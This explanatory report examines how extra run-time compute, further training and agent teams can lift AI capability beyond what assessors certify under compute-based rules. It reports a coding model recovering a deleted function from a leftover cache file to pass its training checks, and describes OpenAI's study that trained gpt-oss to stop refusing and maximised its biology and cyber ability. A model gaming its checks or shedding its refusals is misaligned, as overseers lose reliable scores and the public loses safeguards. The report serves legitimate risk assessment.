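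Testing a model at the length it was trained on shows an assessor everything more tokens can add only if the model stops improving at that length. If it keeps improving, a customer with a larger budget can get better performance than the developer or the assessor has observed. Outsiders can rarely tell which kind of model they have, because developers don't publish how much compute they spend on each task in training.

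### Models released since summer 2026

There is less evidence on the latest models. In *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026), Noeri, a company that sells customised open-weight models, published scores for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol at different effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it answers. Going from the lowest setting tested to the highest raised Opus 5.5's score from 52% to 55% on questions in finance and law, from 29% to 36% on business operations, and from 16% to 19% on longer legal work. GPT-6.2 Sol gained 3 to 5 points on the same tests. The cost per task rose two- to fivefold.

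Noeri was comparing these models with its own product and had an interest in making them look expensive, and several of the gains barely exceed the margins of error. Still, modest gains are what one would expect in professional work that a model can't easily check. Spending also rose only slightly in these tests, whereas AISI's cybersecurity tests increased the budget 20-fold.

The newest models still seem to have room to improve with more compute on tasks where there is more to check. *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026) tests whether agents can lay out the components of analogue circuits. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 using 11 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 using 35 million, so a weaker model can't match a stronger one just by using more tokens. The GPT models made more tool calls on larger circuits, and their scores fell less as circuits grew. *AnalogLayoutWorld* infers that most of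 the agents could benefit from still more compute, but it bases this on comparing circuits of different sizes, not on running the same circuit with different amounts of compute.

Token budgets have kept growing. On MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not, on work that would have taken an engineer weeks. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) reports that by August 2026 some evaluations of frontier models needed hundreds of millions of tokens, and that AISI had begun publishing tools to help assessors decide when to stop adding tokens.

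## How much does further training add, and can it create new abilities?

Unlike more tokens or better scaffolds, further training changes a model's weights, and it can add a great deal of capability. OpenAI's post-training raised GPT-4's score on METR's 2024 tasks from 5% to 30%. A developer can train a model further in this way after an assessor has certified it, and so can anyone who has downloaded the weights.

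### Three training routes

The simplest form of further training is imitation, in which the trainer adjusts the weights to make each successive token of an example answer more probable. The model can learn facts, formats and methods this way, but good examples of difficult work are expensive to produce.

In distillation, a stronger model writes the training examples, including its reasoning steps where these are available. These examples are quickly getting cheaper to generate because the cost of running a model of a given ability is falling. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* calculates that the cost of reaching a given score on one composite set of AI tests falls about 73-fold a year.

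Reinforcement learning needs no example answers, only problems whose results a program can check. In a common version, the model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt gets a mark r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The trainer then works out how much better or worse each attempt was than the group:

A = (r − r̄)/σ

Here r̄ is the group's average mark and σ is the standard deviation of the marks. Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If one attempt in 16 succeeds, its A is about 3.9, while each failure gets about −0.26, so a single rare success strongly influences the weights. If all 16 fail, every mark equals the average and every A is zero. The model then learns nothing from that problem, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity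 in LLMs*.

The method works only as well as the check it relies on. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a coding model whose training included rebuilding features deleted from a program. In one case, the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. This kind of training can therefore raise scores by teaching a model to exploit flaws in its exercises.

### What it costs

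The cost of further training ranges from a rounding error to more than the cost of pretraining:

| Model | Training counted | Compute relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | All post-training | About 0.2% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Reinforcement learning, after imitating another model | Under 0.01% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Reinforcement learning, after imitating another model | Under 1% |
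| DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning | About 20% |
| Composer 1.5 | All post-training | Over 100% |

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek used 2.66 million GPU hours to pretrain V3 and only 5,000 to post-train it. At the report's assumed price of $2 per GPU hour, the post-training cost $10,000. Part of the post-training taught V3 to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 models, and the $10,000 presumably excludes the cost of training those models.

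*How far can reasoning models scale?*, published in May 2025 by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the reinforcement learning used to turn DeepSeek-V3 into DeepSeek-R1 cost about $1 million. It also reports that Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra got similar scores to R1 with a much smaller reinforcement learning stage relative to its pretraining, but Nvidia's model had first learned from answers that R1 wrote. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning had learned from OpenAI's o3-mini. Once one developer has paid to discover a way of reasoning, others can apparently copy much of it for far less.

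Reinforcement learning's share of training compute has grown quickly since 2024. OpenAI used ten times as much compute to train o3 as it had for o1, which it released four months earlier, and Epoch AI thinks the figure almost certainly refers to reasoning training alone. OpenAI prioritized post-training for GPT-5 because extra compute brought larger gains there, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. *Introducing Composer 1.5*, from the maker of the popular coding tool Cursor, reports that the company scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the pretrained model it had used for Composer 1, and that post-training took more compute than pretraining had. This doesn't show that the largest developers have reached the same point, because post-training may still have used a modest amount of compute if the original model took little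 to pretrain.

In Cursor's later figures, the 20-fold increase in compute from Composer 1 to Composer 1.5 raised scores from 38.0% to 44.2% on Cursor's own test, from 40.0% to 47.9% on Terminal-Bench and from 56.9% to 65.9% on SWE-bench Multilingual. These gains of 6 to 9 points are useful but small for so much extra compute.

Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, argues that such poor returns are typical. In OpenAI's published charts for o1, a hundredfold increase in run-time compute raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The second slope is about half the first, so matching the first gain through reinforcement learning would take about 10,000 times as much training. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) finds the observation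 interesting but the data thin, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes. It also cites a study in which a better training algorithm more than doubled the slope.

Researchers also disagree about how far reinforcement learning's share of training compute should rise. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), a study of how reasoning improves with compute, finds that this share should grow with the total budget. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), which is mostly theoretical, finds that the best share rises and then falls, with pretraining always taking the most compute. If the second result holds for large models, developers will eventually need better pretrained models to keep improving capabilities, and a cap on pretraining would limit them more than the recent growth in reinforcement learning suggests.

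### A tenfold gain from reasoning training

The best-known estimate of the benefit comes from Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), which measures it as a compute-equivalent gain. Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models as pretraining compute increased, then used it to compare o1 with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. The gain was about 9x on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and broadly similar for other pairs of models and on two mathematics tests. Estimates for Anthropic's Claude models ranged from 1x to 100x and centred on about 10x. The reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute than the models they were compared with.

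Only part of this gain comes from training, because reasoning models also write much more before they answer. Epoch AI compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its extended thinking mode, and attributed roughly half of the gain to training and half to longer thinking. The two gains multiply, so each half of a tenfold gain is about threefold. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so some of the threefold gain credited to training comes from extra run-time compute.

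The estimate also assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, which Anthropic has not confirmed. It ignores improvements in pretraining methods, which could make the true gain larger. Tenfold is a reasonable order of magnitude for the first reasoning models on tests that suit them, but the estimate is no more precise than that.

Reasoning models did no better than non-reasoning models on about 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined, but beat them by more than 5 percentage points on most of the others. The gains were largest in mathematics and programming, and close to zero in creative writing and in guessing where a photograph was taken. A likely reason is that a program can check a mathematical answer but not the quality of a story. If so, training should help more with hacking than with laboratory work.

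Later models are much more capable than the first reasoning models, possibly without new pretraining. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and that post-training alone produced 18 months of improvement. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI may instead have built o3 on the newer GPT-4.1. If SemiAnalysis is right, a limit on pretraining would not have prevented any of those releases.

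Small models can gain as much by learning from larger ones, judging by Davidson and colleagues' estimate of a tenfold gain from fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations. Epoch AI calls the scores of Phi-4-reasoning, which has only 14 billion parameters, impressive, but cautions that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. It also expects that no amount of teaching will make a model below some size a strong general agent.

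### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released the weights of its reasoning model gpt-oss in August 2025, allowing anyone to train it further, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous an outsider could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good infrastructure, relevant data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but who could not have trained such a model from scratch. They played this attacker, using OpenAI's best internal methods for reinforcement learning.

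They first trained the model to stop refusing, which nearly eliminated refusals and did little harm to its general ability. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in two fields, giving it a web browser for biology and training it on capture-the-flag challenges for cybersecurity. They compared it with a version of OpenAI's o3 without refusals. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" capability level in both fields. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

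The further-trained gpt-oss did worse than o3 overall. In biology, it beat o3 by one point on one internal test and scored lower on the rest. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it was about level with o3 on average and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek-R1. It answered written questions very well but fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had built training data for that skill. Having the model answer many times and taking the most common answer didn't help. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

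Part of the improvement in biology came from ending refusals, and Wallace and colleagues had not expected a dramatic change in general ability. OpenAI had already put gpt-oss through extensive reinforcement learning, so the model already had the easiest gains. The whole reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1 cost roughly a million dollars, so spending that much on a model that has had little such training might achieve far more.

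The study is a serious attempt to measure what most assessments leave to guesswork, but it covers only one model, one range of budgets and the methods of mid-2025. A government could spend a hundred times as much, and methods have improved since. The researchers left out AI self-improvement, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because they thought fine-tuning was unlikely to bring gpt-oss close to the threshold. They also didn't further train the rival open models, so the comparison overstates the risk gpt-oss added and leaves the worst case for those rivals unmeasured. Stronger open models have appeared since.

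### A larger effort on a stronger open model

Cursor's work on Composer 2 shows what a well-funded outsider can do with such a model, though Cursor's aim was to build a product. The company started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor first continued pretraining on a large dataset made up mostly of code, then used reinforcement learning on tasks that closely imitated its customers' sessions, with the same tools and scaffold.

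| Test | Kimi K2.5, measured by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, reported by Moonshot | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0% | None | 61.3% |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3% | 50.8% | 61.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1% | 73.0% | 73.7% |

Composer 2 gained 25 points on CursorBench, which put it above Claude Opus 4.6 (58.2%) and close to GPT-5.4 (63.9%). But Cursor wrote this test from its own engineers' work and trained Composer 2 in the same scaffold it used for testing. On SWE-bench Multilingual, most of the apparent gain disappears when measured from Moonshot's own score for Kimi. The Terminal-Bench gain is the most convincing, because it is still about 11 points when measured from Moonshot's figure.

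In May 2026, Cursor released Composer 2.5, trained from the same Kimi weights using 25 times as many synthetic tasks. Cursor describes it as a substantial improvement over Composer 2. If an assessor had certified Kimi K2.5, a company that did not build the model would have raised its performance twice within a few months. The tests measured ordinary software work, but breaking into computer systems also requires some of the command-line skills that Terminal-Bench covers.

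### Rare successes made common

A model that does better after reinforcement learning may have learned something new, or it may have become more reliable at something it could already do occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to distinguish these possibilities by comparing models' pass@k scores before and after training. If training had created new abilities, the trained model should have stayed ahead however many attempts (k) each model got.

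With one attempt per problem, the trained models beat the original models on mathematics, coding and questions about images. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the original models caught up and usually overtook them. On one set of mathematics problems, given 128 attempts, a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems before training than after it. In another comparison, the trained model began with a lead of nearly 30% and still fell behind.

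Lucky guesses could explain the original models' success, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a test of school mathematics, the original model had solved 25 very hard questions and gave at least one soundly reasoned solution to 24 of them. The trained model did so for 23 out of 25. The pattern also appeared in coding, where a program must pass a series of checks and guessing almost never works.

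Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model choose lines of reasoning it already had, and that the model loses some others. This is because the training makes frequent successes more frequent but gives the model nothing to learn from on problems it never solves. With distillation, by contrast, a student model could learn reasoning from a teacher model that the student had not produced before.

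These experiments used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and problems that required a single answer without tools. Yue and colleagues suggested that longer training and repeated interaction with an environment might change the result.

### Evidence that training can add abilities

Liu and colleagues tried longer training in their 2025 project, ProRL. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that ProRL extended what a model could solve on puzzles with letters on a grid, where it had initially done badly. But the training data was large and varied, which makes it hard to tell what caused the improvement.

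Sun and colleagues therefore built a cleaner test from puzzles that no model could have seen in pretraining. To generate them, they took the rules of an old computer game about sorting robots and invented a new programming language for it. On one family of puzzles, a model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts each. After reinforcement learning on 742 similar problems, it solved all 100.

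Pass-or-fail marking alone had failed because every attempt got zero. The researchers therefore began by giving partial credit for each check that a program passed. This moved the model towards working solutions, although it still almost never produced a complete one. They then switched to pass-or-fail marking. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps, then suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

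This is strong evidence against a general rule that reinforcement learning cannot produce abilities beyond those a model would already show given many attempts. However, it comes from an artificial puzzle. In tests on other problem families, Sun and colleagues found that trained models could handle harder versions and combinations of what they had practised, but did poorly when a problem required a different kind of solution.

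A few examples from a teacher can also help a model improve when its own attempts all score zero. Cai and colleagues gave five models 256 attempts at each of a set of mathematics problems, then picked 20 problems for each model that were just within or just beyond that model's reach. They trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to these problems, then used reinforcement learning, and repeated the cycle three times. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

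Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, suggest that each side has seen part of the same process. In their analysis, training pushes each possible next token in proportion to the probability the model already gives it. Early on, moderately good choices that the model often makes get nearly all of the push, and the range of solvable problems can shrink. Once those choices are nearly certain, their probabilities stop rising, and a better but rarer choice can start to become more likely. Stopping training early would then give results like those of Yue and colleagues, and training longer would give results more like ProRL's. The mathematics mostly covers single-token answers, so this explanation is plausible but not yet established.

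### Agents that use tools

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, extended the question to models that act in several rounds. Their measure, PASS@(k,T), is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt may use tools for at most T rounds. They define a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it can solve at least once, given unlimited attempts of up to T rounds each. Training expands the boundary if it adds a problem to this set, and brings an efficiency improvement if it makes the model succeed more often on a single attempt at a problem it could already solve.

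They trained a model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions using a search tool. One version learned by reinforcement learning and another by imitating expert solutions to the same 200 problems. They then gave each version 64 attempts, with up to five rounds of searching, at 100 problems of each kind:

| Type of problem | Solved before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning | Gained by reinforcement learning | Lost by reinforcement learning |
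|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics without tools | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Two chained searches | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

In a chained search, the second query depends on the first result. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, the model must first identify the director. On these problems, the version trained by reinforcement learning widened its lead as the number of attempts grew, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues had found in mathematics. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands the capability boundary of agents on tasks with dependent steps.

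The numbers are too small to support such a firm conclusion. Only six chained problems changed between solved and unsolved, and chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as five to one about 22% of the time. The gains and losses were also identical for independent searches, which counts against the idea that dependent steps are what matters. The contrast with imitation is more convincing. On chained searches, reinforcement learning solved nine problems that the imitating version could not, and failed on only one that the imitating version solved.

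Cursor saw something similar at a much larger scale. As it trained Composer 2, both the average score and the best score from several attempts kept rising, so the model became more reliable without narrowing the range of problems it could solve. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* interprets this as a sign that the model was learning to solve more problems.

Unlimited attempts are also an awkward standard, because a language model gives every possible token at least a tiny probability and would eventually write any solution by accident, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. In practice, a capability boundary exists only for a stated number of attempts. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 53% chance of failing 64 attempts in a row, and so making the problem look impossible. The two sides therefore disagree more about how rare a success can be for training to still make it common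 than about whether training creates abilities from nothing.

### What many attempts reveal in advance

For a certificate, the estimate of what further training could add depends on how many attempts the assessor can run. Suppose a model breaks into 30 of the regulator's 100 practice machines on its first attempt and into 55 within 256 attempts. If reinforcement learning only makes rare successes common, 55 is a cautious estimate of what further training could achieve. It is probably too high, because Yue and colleagues found that all six training algorithms they tried left first-attempt success far below the original model's score with 256 attempts. The assessor should still treat this model as over the threshold of 50.

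The assessor should also run this test on any earlier versions of the model that attackers could obtain. If reinforcement learning narrows a model's range, many attempts with the finished model may miss solutions that the pretrained model would occasionally find.

The rarer a success is, the more it costs to find. An assessor needs about 3/p attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, where p is the chance of success on each attempt. That is about 300 attempts per task if p is 1%, and 30,000 if p is 0.01%. AISI's long cybersecurity runs cost about $10 each on average. At that price, testing a single task would cost about $3,000 in the first case and $300,000 in the second.

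New abilities are hardest to tell apart from efficiency improvements on long tasks. On a task of 100 essential steps, a model that is 90% reliable per step succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts, so almost any test would record a failure. If training raises that reliability to 99%, the gain on each step is only an efficiency improvement, but success on the whole task jumps to 37% and looks like a new ability. This may partly explain why Epoch AI finds that reinforcement learning has enabled models to complete tasks, including many of METR's, that they could not complete before with any amount of run-time compute.

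Scoring the separate steps would reveal some of this in advance. In the robot puzzles, partial credit showed that the model was making progress while its score for complete solutions was still zero. But partial credit does not predict how far training will go. In that experiment it stopped improving early, long before the sudden rise to nearly 100%.

The effect of learning from a teacher is even harder to predict, because the new ability comes from outside the model. In experiments by Cai and colleagues, training on just sixty well-chosen problems with worked solutions enabled a model to solve mathematics problems that it had not solved in 256 attempts. An assessor cannot find out what a future teacher could add by giving the student more attempts, and that teacher may not exist until after the certificate is issued.

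## Can run-time computing and teams of agents make up for a limit on training?

A regulator could limit the gains from further training by capping the total compute that goes into a model's weights. This cap would not limit how much compute people use to run the model afterwards. If enough run-time compute can substitute for training, a model trained within the cap could perform like one trained with more compute than the cap allows.

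### Ord's conversion rule

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, raised this problem for laws based on training compute in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Ord offers a rule of thumb for adding the two kinds of compute together. It counts in orders of magnitude, each of which is a tenfold increase:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of training compute + 0.7 × extra orders of run-time compute

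Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and a user then gives it 10,000 times the usual run-time compute. That is four extra orders of magnitude, so the equivalent training exponent is 24 + 0.7 × 4, or about 27. The model would perform roughly like one trained with 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times as many. The European and Californian laws would not cover it, because they apply only above 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ training operations, respectively.

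The 0.7 comes from a range of 0.5 to 1 in earlier research. At 0.5, the same model would match one trained with 10²⁶ operations, and at 1 it would match one trained with 10²⁸. The estimate of equivalent training compute is therefore uncertain by a factor of 100, even if the rule holds.

Few companies could afford such a multiplier for every customer, because a hundredfold increase in run-time compute means the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks. For a single task, however, the increase costs little compared with training. By Ord's rough figures, a GPT-4-level model is trained on about 10 trillion tokens and writes about 1,000 per answer. Someone who wanted one answer could generate trillions of tokens before the running cost rivalled the training cost. As Ord notes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), a thief who wants help with a chemical or biological weapon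 needs high performance on only a few tasks, so run-time scaling increases the number of models worth stealing.

Ord's main reservation is that many techniques reach a plateau, beyond which extra compute doesn't help. Developers have been moving these plateaus to higher levels of compute. OpenAI's o3, for example, could make use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model at the time.

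In February 2025, Ord warned that run-time scaling could "break" regulation by training compute, but by October he said more cautiously that it would "complicate" it. One reason he gives is that the models with the most training also benefit from run-time compute, so they will probably remain the most capable. This is reassuring for a regulator who wants to know which models are strongest, but less so for one enforcing a capability cap, since a model can cross a danger threshold while a larger one is still more capable.

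### An L-shaped curve

Ord's conversion rule draws on a 2023 study for Epoch AI by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson. They looked at five techniques that change how much compute a model needs in training or at run time, including searching through possible moves in a game, sampling many answers, and prompting a model to reason step by step. Their estimates depend on the task:

| Kind of task | Reduction in training compute | Increase in run-time compute needed to compensate |
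|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need specific facts or narrow skills | About 10x | 10x to 100x |
| Tasks that involve sequential reasoning or split into easier parts | About 100x | 100x to 1,000x |
| Tasks with cheap checks and many parallel attempts | 1,000x to 10,000x | 100,000x to 1,000,000x |

A chart can show how far run-time compute can replace training compute. Training compute runs along the bottom and run-time compute up the side, and each step on either axis is a tenfold increase. A line joining every combination that scores, say, 70% is shaped like an L with a rounded corner. On the left it is almost vertical, because a model with any less training would not score 70% however long it ran. Around the corner the line slopes, and a developer can train a model less by using more compute at run time. Towards the right it is almost flat, because further training no longer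 saves much run-time compute. The line for a score of 80% has the same shape but lies further up and to the right.

A cap on training compute is a vertical line on this chart. Extra run-time compute moves a model up that line, across the curves for higher and higher scores, but the model can never reach a curve that lies entirely to the right of the cap. The width of the curves' sloping part therefore determines how far past the cap a model can get.

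Villalobos and Atkinson thought the trade between training and run-time computing usually spanned one or two orders of magnitude. They thought combining techniques could extend this to two or three, but expected little from adding more, since many techniques work in similar ways. Even with new inventions, they did not expect the span to exceed three or four. In an article on the economics of AI, Epoch AI likewise says the useful span is often a few orders of magnitude, with diminishing returns outside it.

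The width of the sloping part can also change with the level of performance. Villalobos and Atkinson tested programs that play the board game Hex by searching through possible moves. For weak programs, it took about 1.6 orders of magnitude more search to replace one order of magnitude of training. For strong programs, 1.1 orders of magnitude more search replaced 1.6 of training, a much better rate. As play approached perfection, the sloping part shrank to a point, and the programs needed a minimum amount of both.

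The largest trades in the table are the least certain because they come from a curve fitted to AlphaCode's programming results and extended over twice the range of the data. Repeated sampling plateaued on an easier mathematics test, and Villalobos and Atkinson say they have low confidence in the programming result. That result still matters for a capability cap because they name hacking as one of the few important tasks where solutions might be easy to check.

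The study also predates reasoning models. A typical model in 2023 answered almost immediately, which left a lot of room to add run-time compute. A reasoning model uses some of that room in normal operation, although its training may also let it benefit from much longer runs.

### Evidence from reasoning models

Fernando Ruiloba Portilla repeated the analysis with newer models in August 2026, during a fellowship at MIRI, using public results on four tests: hard science questions (GPQA Diamond), competition mathematics, Humanity's Last Exam, and reasoning about long documents. Ruiloba Portilla grouped the results by training compute and number of tokens used, then averaged the ten best scores in each group.

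Models with more training scored higher at every token budget. Gains from each tenfold increase in tokens shrank as budgets grew, for models from every half-year release period. Newer models generally kept improving up to larger budgets than older ones.

Ruiloba Portilla estimates that replacing one order of magnitude of training compute takes about 1.4 orders of run-time compute. The estimate comes from GPQA Diamond, where models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens across the whole test to reach 70%, and models trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. But 1.6 million is only 14.4 times 111,300, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, while 1.4 orders would be a factor of 25. Although both figures fit Villalobos and Atkinson's estimate of one to two orders, the error makes a large difference to any extrapolation.

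Counting tokens probably overstates how much extra run-time computing is needed to make up for less training. When a developer uses ten times as much computing to train a model in the standard way, the model has about three times as many parameters, by Ord's estimate, and needs about three times as much computing per token. A model with less training would then need 14 times as many tokens to match it, but only four or five times as much computing. The ratio depends on the models, since many developers now train smaller models on more data than is standard.

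The plateaus are also weaker evidence than they look. Each curve joins the scores of different models, whose token budgets mostly reflect how their developers set up the models. If the models that write the most tokens are not the best ones, the curve will flatten even if every model on it could still improve with more tokens. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that the analysis also leaves out repeated sampling. AISI gave individual models larger budgets on cybersecurity tasks and found that the newest were still improving at tens of millions of tokens.

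Comparing two versions of one model avoids some of these problems. OpenAI released gpt-oss in a small and a large version, and trained the large one with about nine times as much compute. The large version scored higher on every test at every effort setting. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much as the small one from the same proportional increase in tokens, so giving both models more tokens widened the gap between them. On tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, the small version gained more. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that larger models make better use of extra tokens on harder tests. The evidence is tentative because there were only two effort settings for each model, but it is important for dangerous capabilities, which are likely to involve hard tasks.

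### Replacing a thousandfold of training

If the exchange rate stayed the same, each further tenfold cut in training would multiply the run-time bill by the same factor again:

| Cut in training compute | Run-time multiplier at 14.4x per step | Run-time multiplier at 1.4 orders per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10x | 14 | 25 |
| 100x | About 210 | About 630 |
| 1,000x | About 3,000 | About 16,000 |

Ord's example, in which 10,000 times the run-time compute replaces a thousandfold increase in training compute, falls between the two estimates in the bottom row, so Ord's exchange rate is reasonable. Its weak point is how far it extrapolates. Ruiloba Portilla measured only one step, on one test, and the bottom row assumes that two more steps would each require the same proportional increase in run-time compute. On most tasks, Villalobos and Atkinson would expect the model to plateau at about that point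 or earlier.

Price offers less protection than the plateau. AISI's long cybersecurity runs cost about $10 each, so multiplying the budget by 3,000 to 16,000 would raise the cost of one attempt to between $30,000 and $160,000. That is too much for most uses, but a government or a well-funded criminal group could pay it, and the price of running models is falling quickly. A regulator who relied on a training cap would need evidence that the plateau exists for the specific dangerous task, because the two analyses report averages across other tasks.

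### What intermediate steps make possible

Computer scientists have also used mathematics to study which problems a network can solve at all. Almost all language models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer does many calculations in parallel, but the layers work one after another, so in a single pass the network can do only a limited number of steps in sequence.

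Suppose someone shuffles five cups by making 1,000 swaps and asks a model for the final order. The effect of each swap depends on the order before it. To answer immediately, the model has to process all 1,000 swaps in, say, 100 layers. If it can write down the new order after every swap, it has to process only one swap at a time.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that a transformer's depth limits how many serial calculations it can do without intermediate steps, and that taking T steps raises the limit to T. The result relies on well-known conjectures in complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems require. In experiments on tasks that seem to need serial calculation, transformers without intermediate steps had to be very deep or failed completely.

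*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a transformer gains little power if its number of reasoning steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. On standard assumptions, it still can't solve every case of a problem as basic as whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the input's length, the transformer gains substantial power on sequential problems. For an input of a million tokens, logarithmic growth means about 20 steps, while proportional growth means about a million.

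These results mean that an assessor can't rule out a certified model solving a problem on the grounds that its network has too few layers, since a longer answer can make up for missing depth. But the theorems show only that some setting of the weights would carry out the steps correctly. A certified model has one particular setting, and its training may never have taught it the right procedure.

The mathematics also assumes that the network makes no mistakes. Real models do make them, and even rare errors add up over a long chain of steps, so a longer answer won't help much unless the model can find and fix them. Longer reasoning also can't supply a fact that the model never learned and can't look up or work out. Experiments are still needed to find out how far a given model gets with a million tokens.

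### Training a better model of the same size

Ord also argues that a developer can turn run-time compute into training data. The developer lets a model think for a long time about many problems, keeps the best answers, and trains a new model of the same size to produce answers of that quality quickly. The new model then gets the same long thinking time, which should produce still better answers for training the next model. Researchers call this iterated distillation and amplification.

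DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero shows that the process can work. It began in 2017 as a network with random weights, which took a board position as input and produced suggested moves and an estimate of who was winning. A search program ran the network thousands of times before every move, and the combination played better than the network alone. After every 25,000 games that the program played against itself, DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the winners of the games.

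After 40 days and 29 million games, AlphaGo Zero stopped improving. With search, it had a rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Without search, the network still had a rating of 3,055, about the level of a human professional. Almost all of that skill came from training on the results of run-time compute. But search still added more than 2,000 points, so distillation had captured only part of the benefit of the extra compute.

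Every game of Go has a clear winner, and mathematics and programming have similar checks, but a developer who wants better essays or laboratory advice has to rely on a less certain judgement of which answers are best. Ord writes that the process could also fail with language models by levelling off early, needing a larger model at each round, or taking too long. In October 2025, Ord added that no laboratory had yet been seen to make it work for language models, which "should give pause". Single rounds are already common, as when DeepSeek trained V3 on the reasoning of its R1 models, but it is uncertain whether many rounds keep adding ability.

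Ruiloba Portilla considers this a more serious challenge to training limits than longer thinking by deployed models, but the evidence is indirect. Running models is getting cheaper, and developers are choosing smaller models for a given amount of training. Both trends make it easier to generate data in bulk, but neither shows that any developer is running the loop. Ruiloba Portilla also cites Huang and colleagues, who found that below a critical size, models can't learn rare and complex tasks even with unlimited data. If so, a model's size would eventually stop the loop.

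Whether the loop gets around a cap on training compute depends on which compute the cap counts. According to Ord, the European Union counts compute used to generate training data towards its threshold. If a cap counted only the operations that adjust the weights, a developer could leave most of the loop's compute uncounted.

### What teams of agents have done

A team of agents is a scaffold that runs many copies of a model at once. Each copy has its own context and tools, and the copies share work through messages, files or a database. A team can therefore use far more run-time compute than one agent could in the same time.

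In September 2026, Anthropic published a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. To produce it, a researcher directed dozens of agents, which wrote about six billion tokens in just under two weeks. The agents coordinated through Prove2Me, a platform that records which statements depend on which. DAPLab (2026), at Columbia University, counts 29,500 intermediate theorems. The proof is 13 million lines long, more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main library of proofs in the same programming language.

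Anthropic then tried the Fermat proof again without Prove2Me or a researcher in charge. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a team of one lead agent and 999 helpers that shared a code repository and an ordinary database. The team finished in 28.7 hours with a third as many tokens as the earlier attempt, and its proof was a seventh as long.

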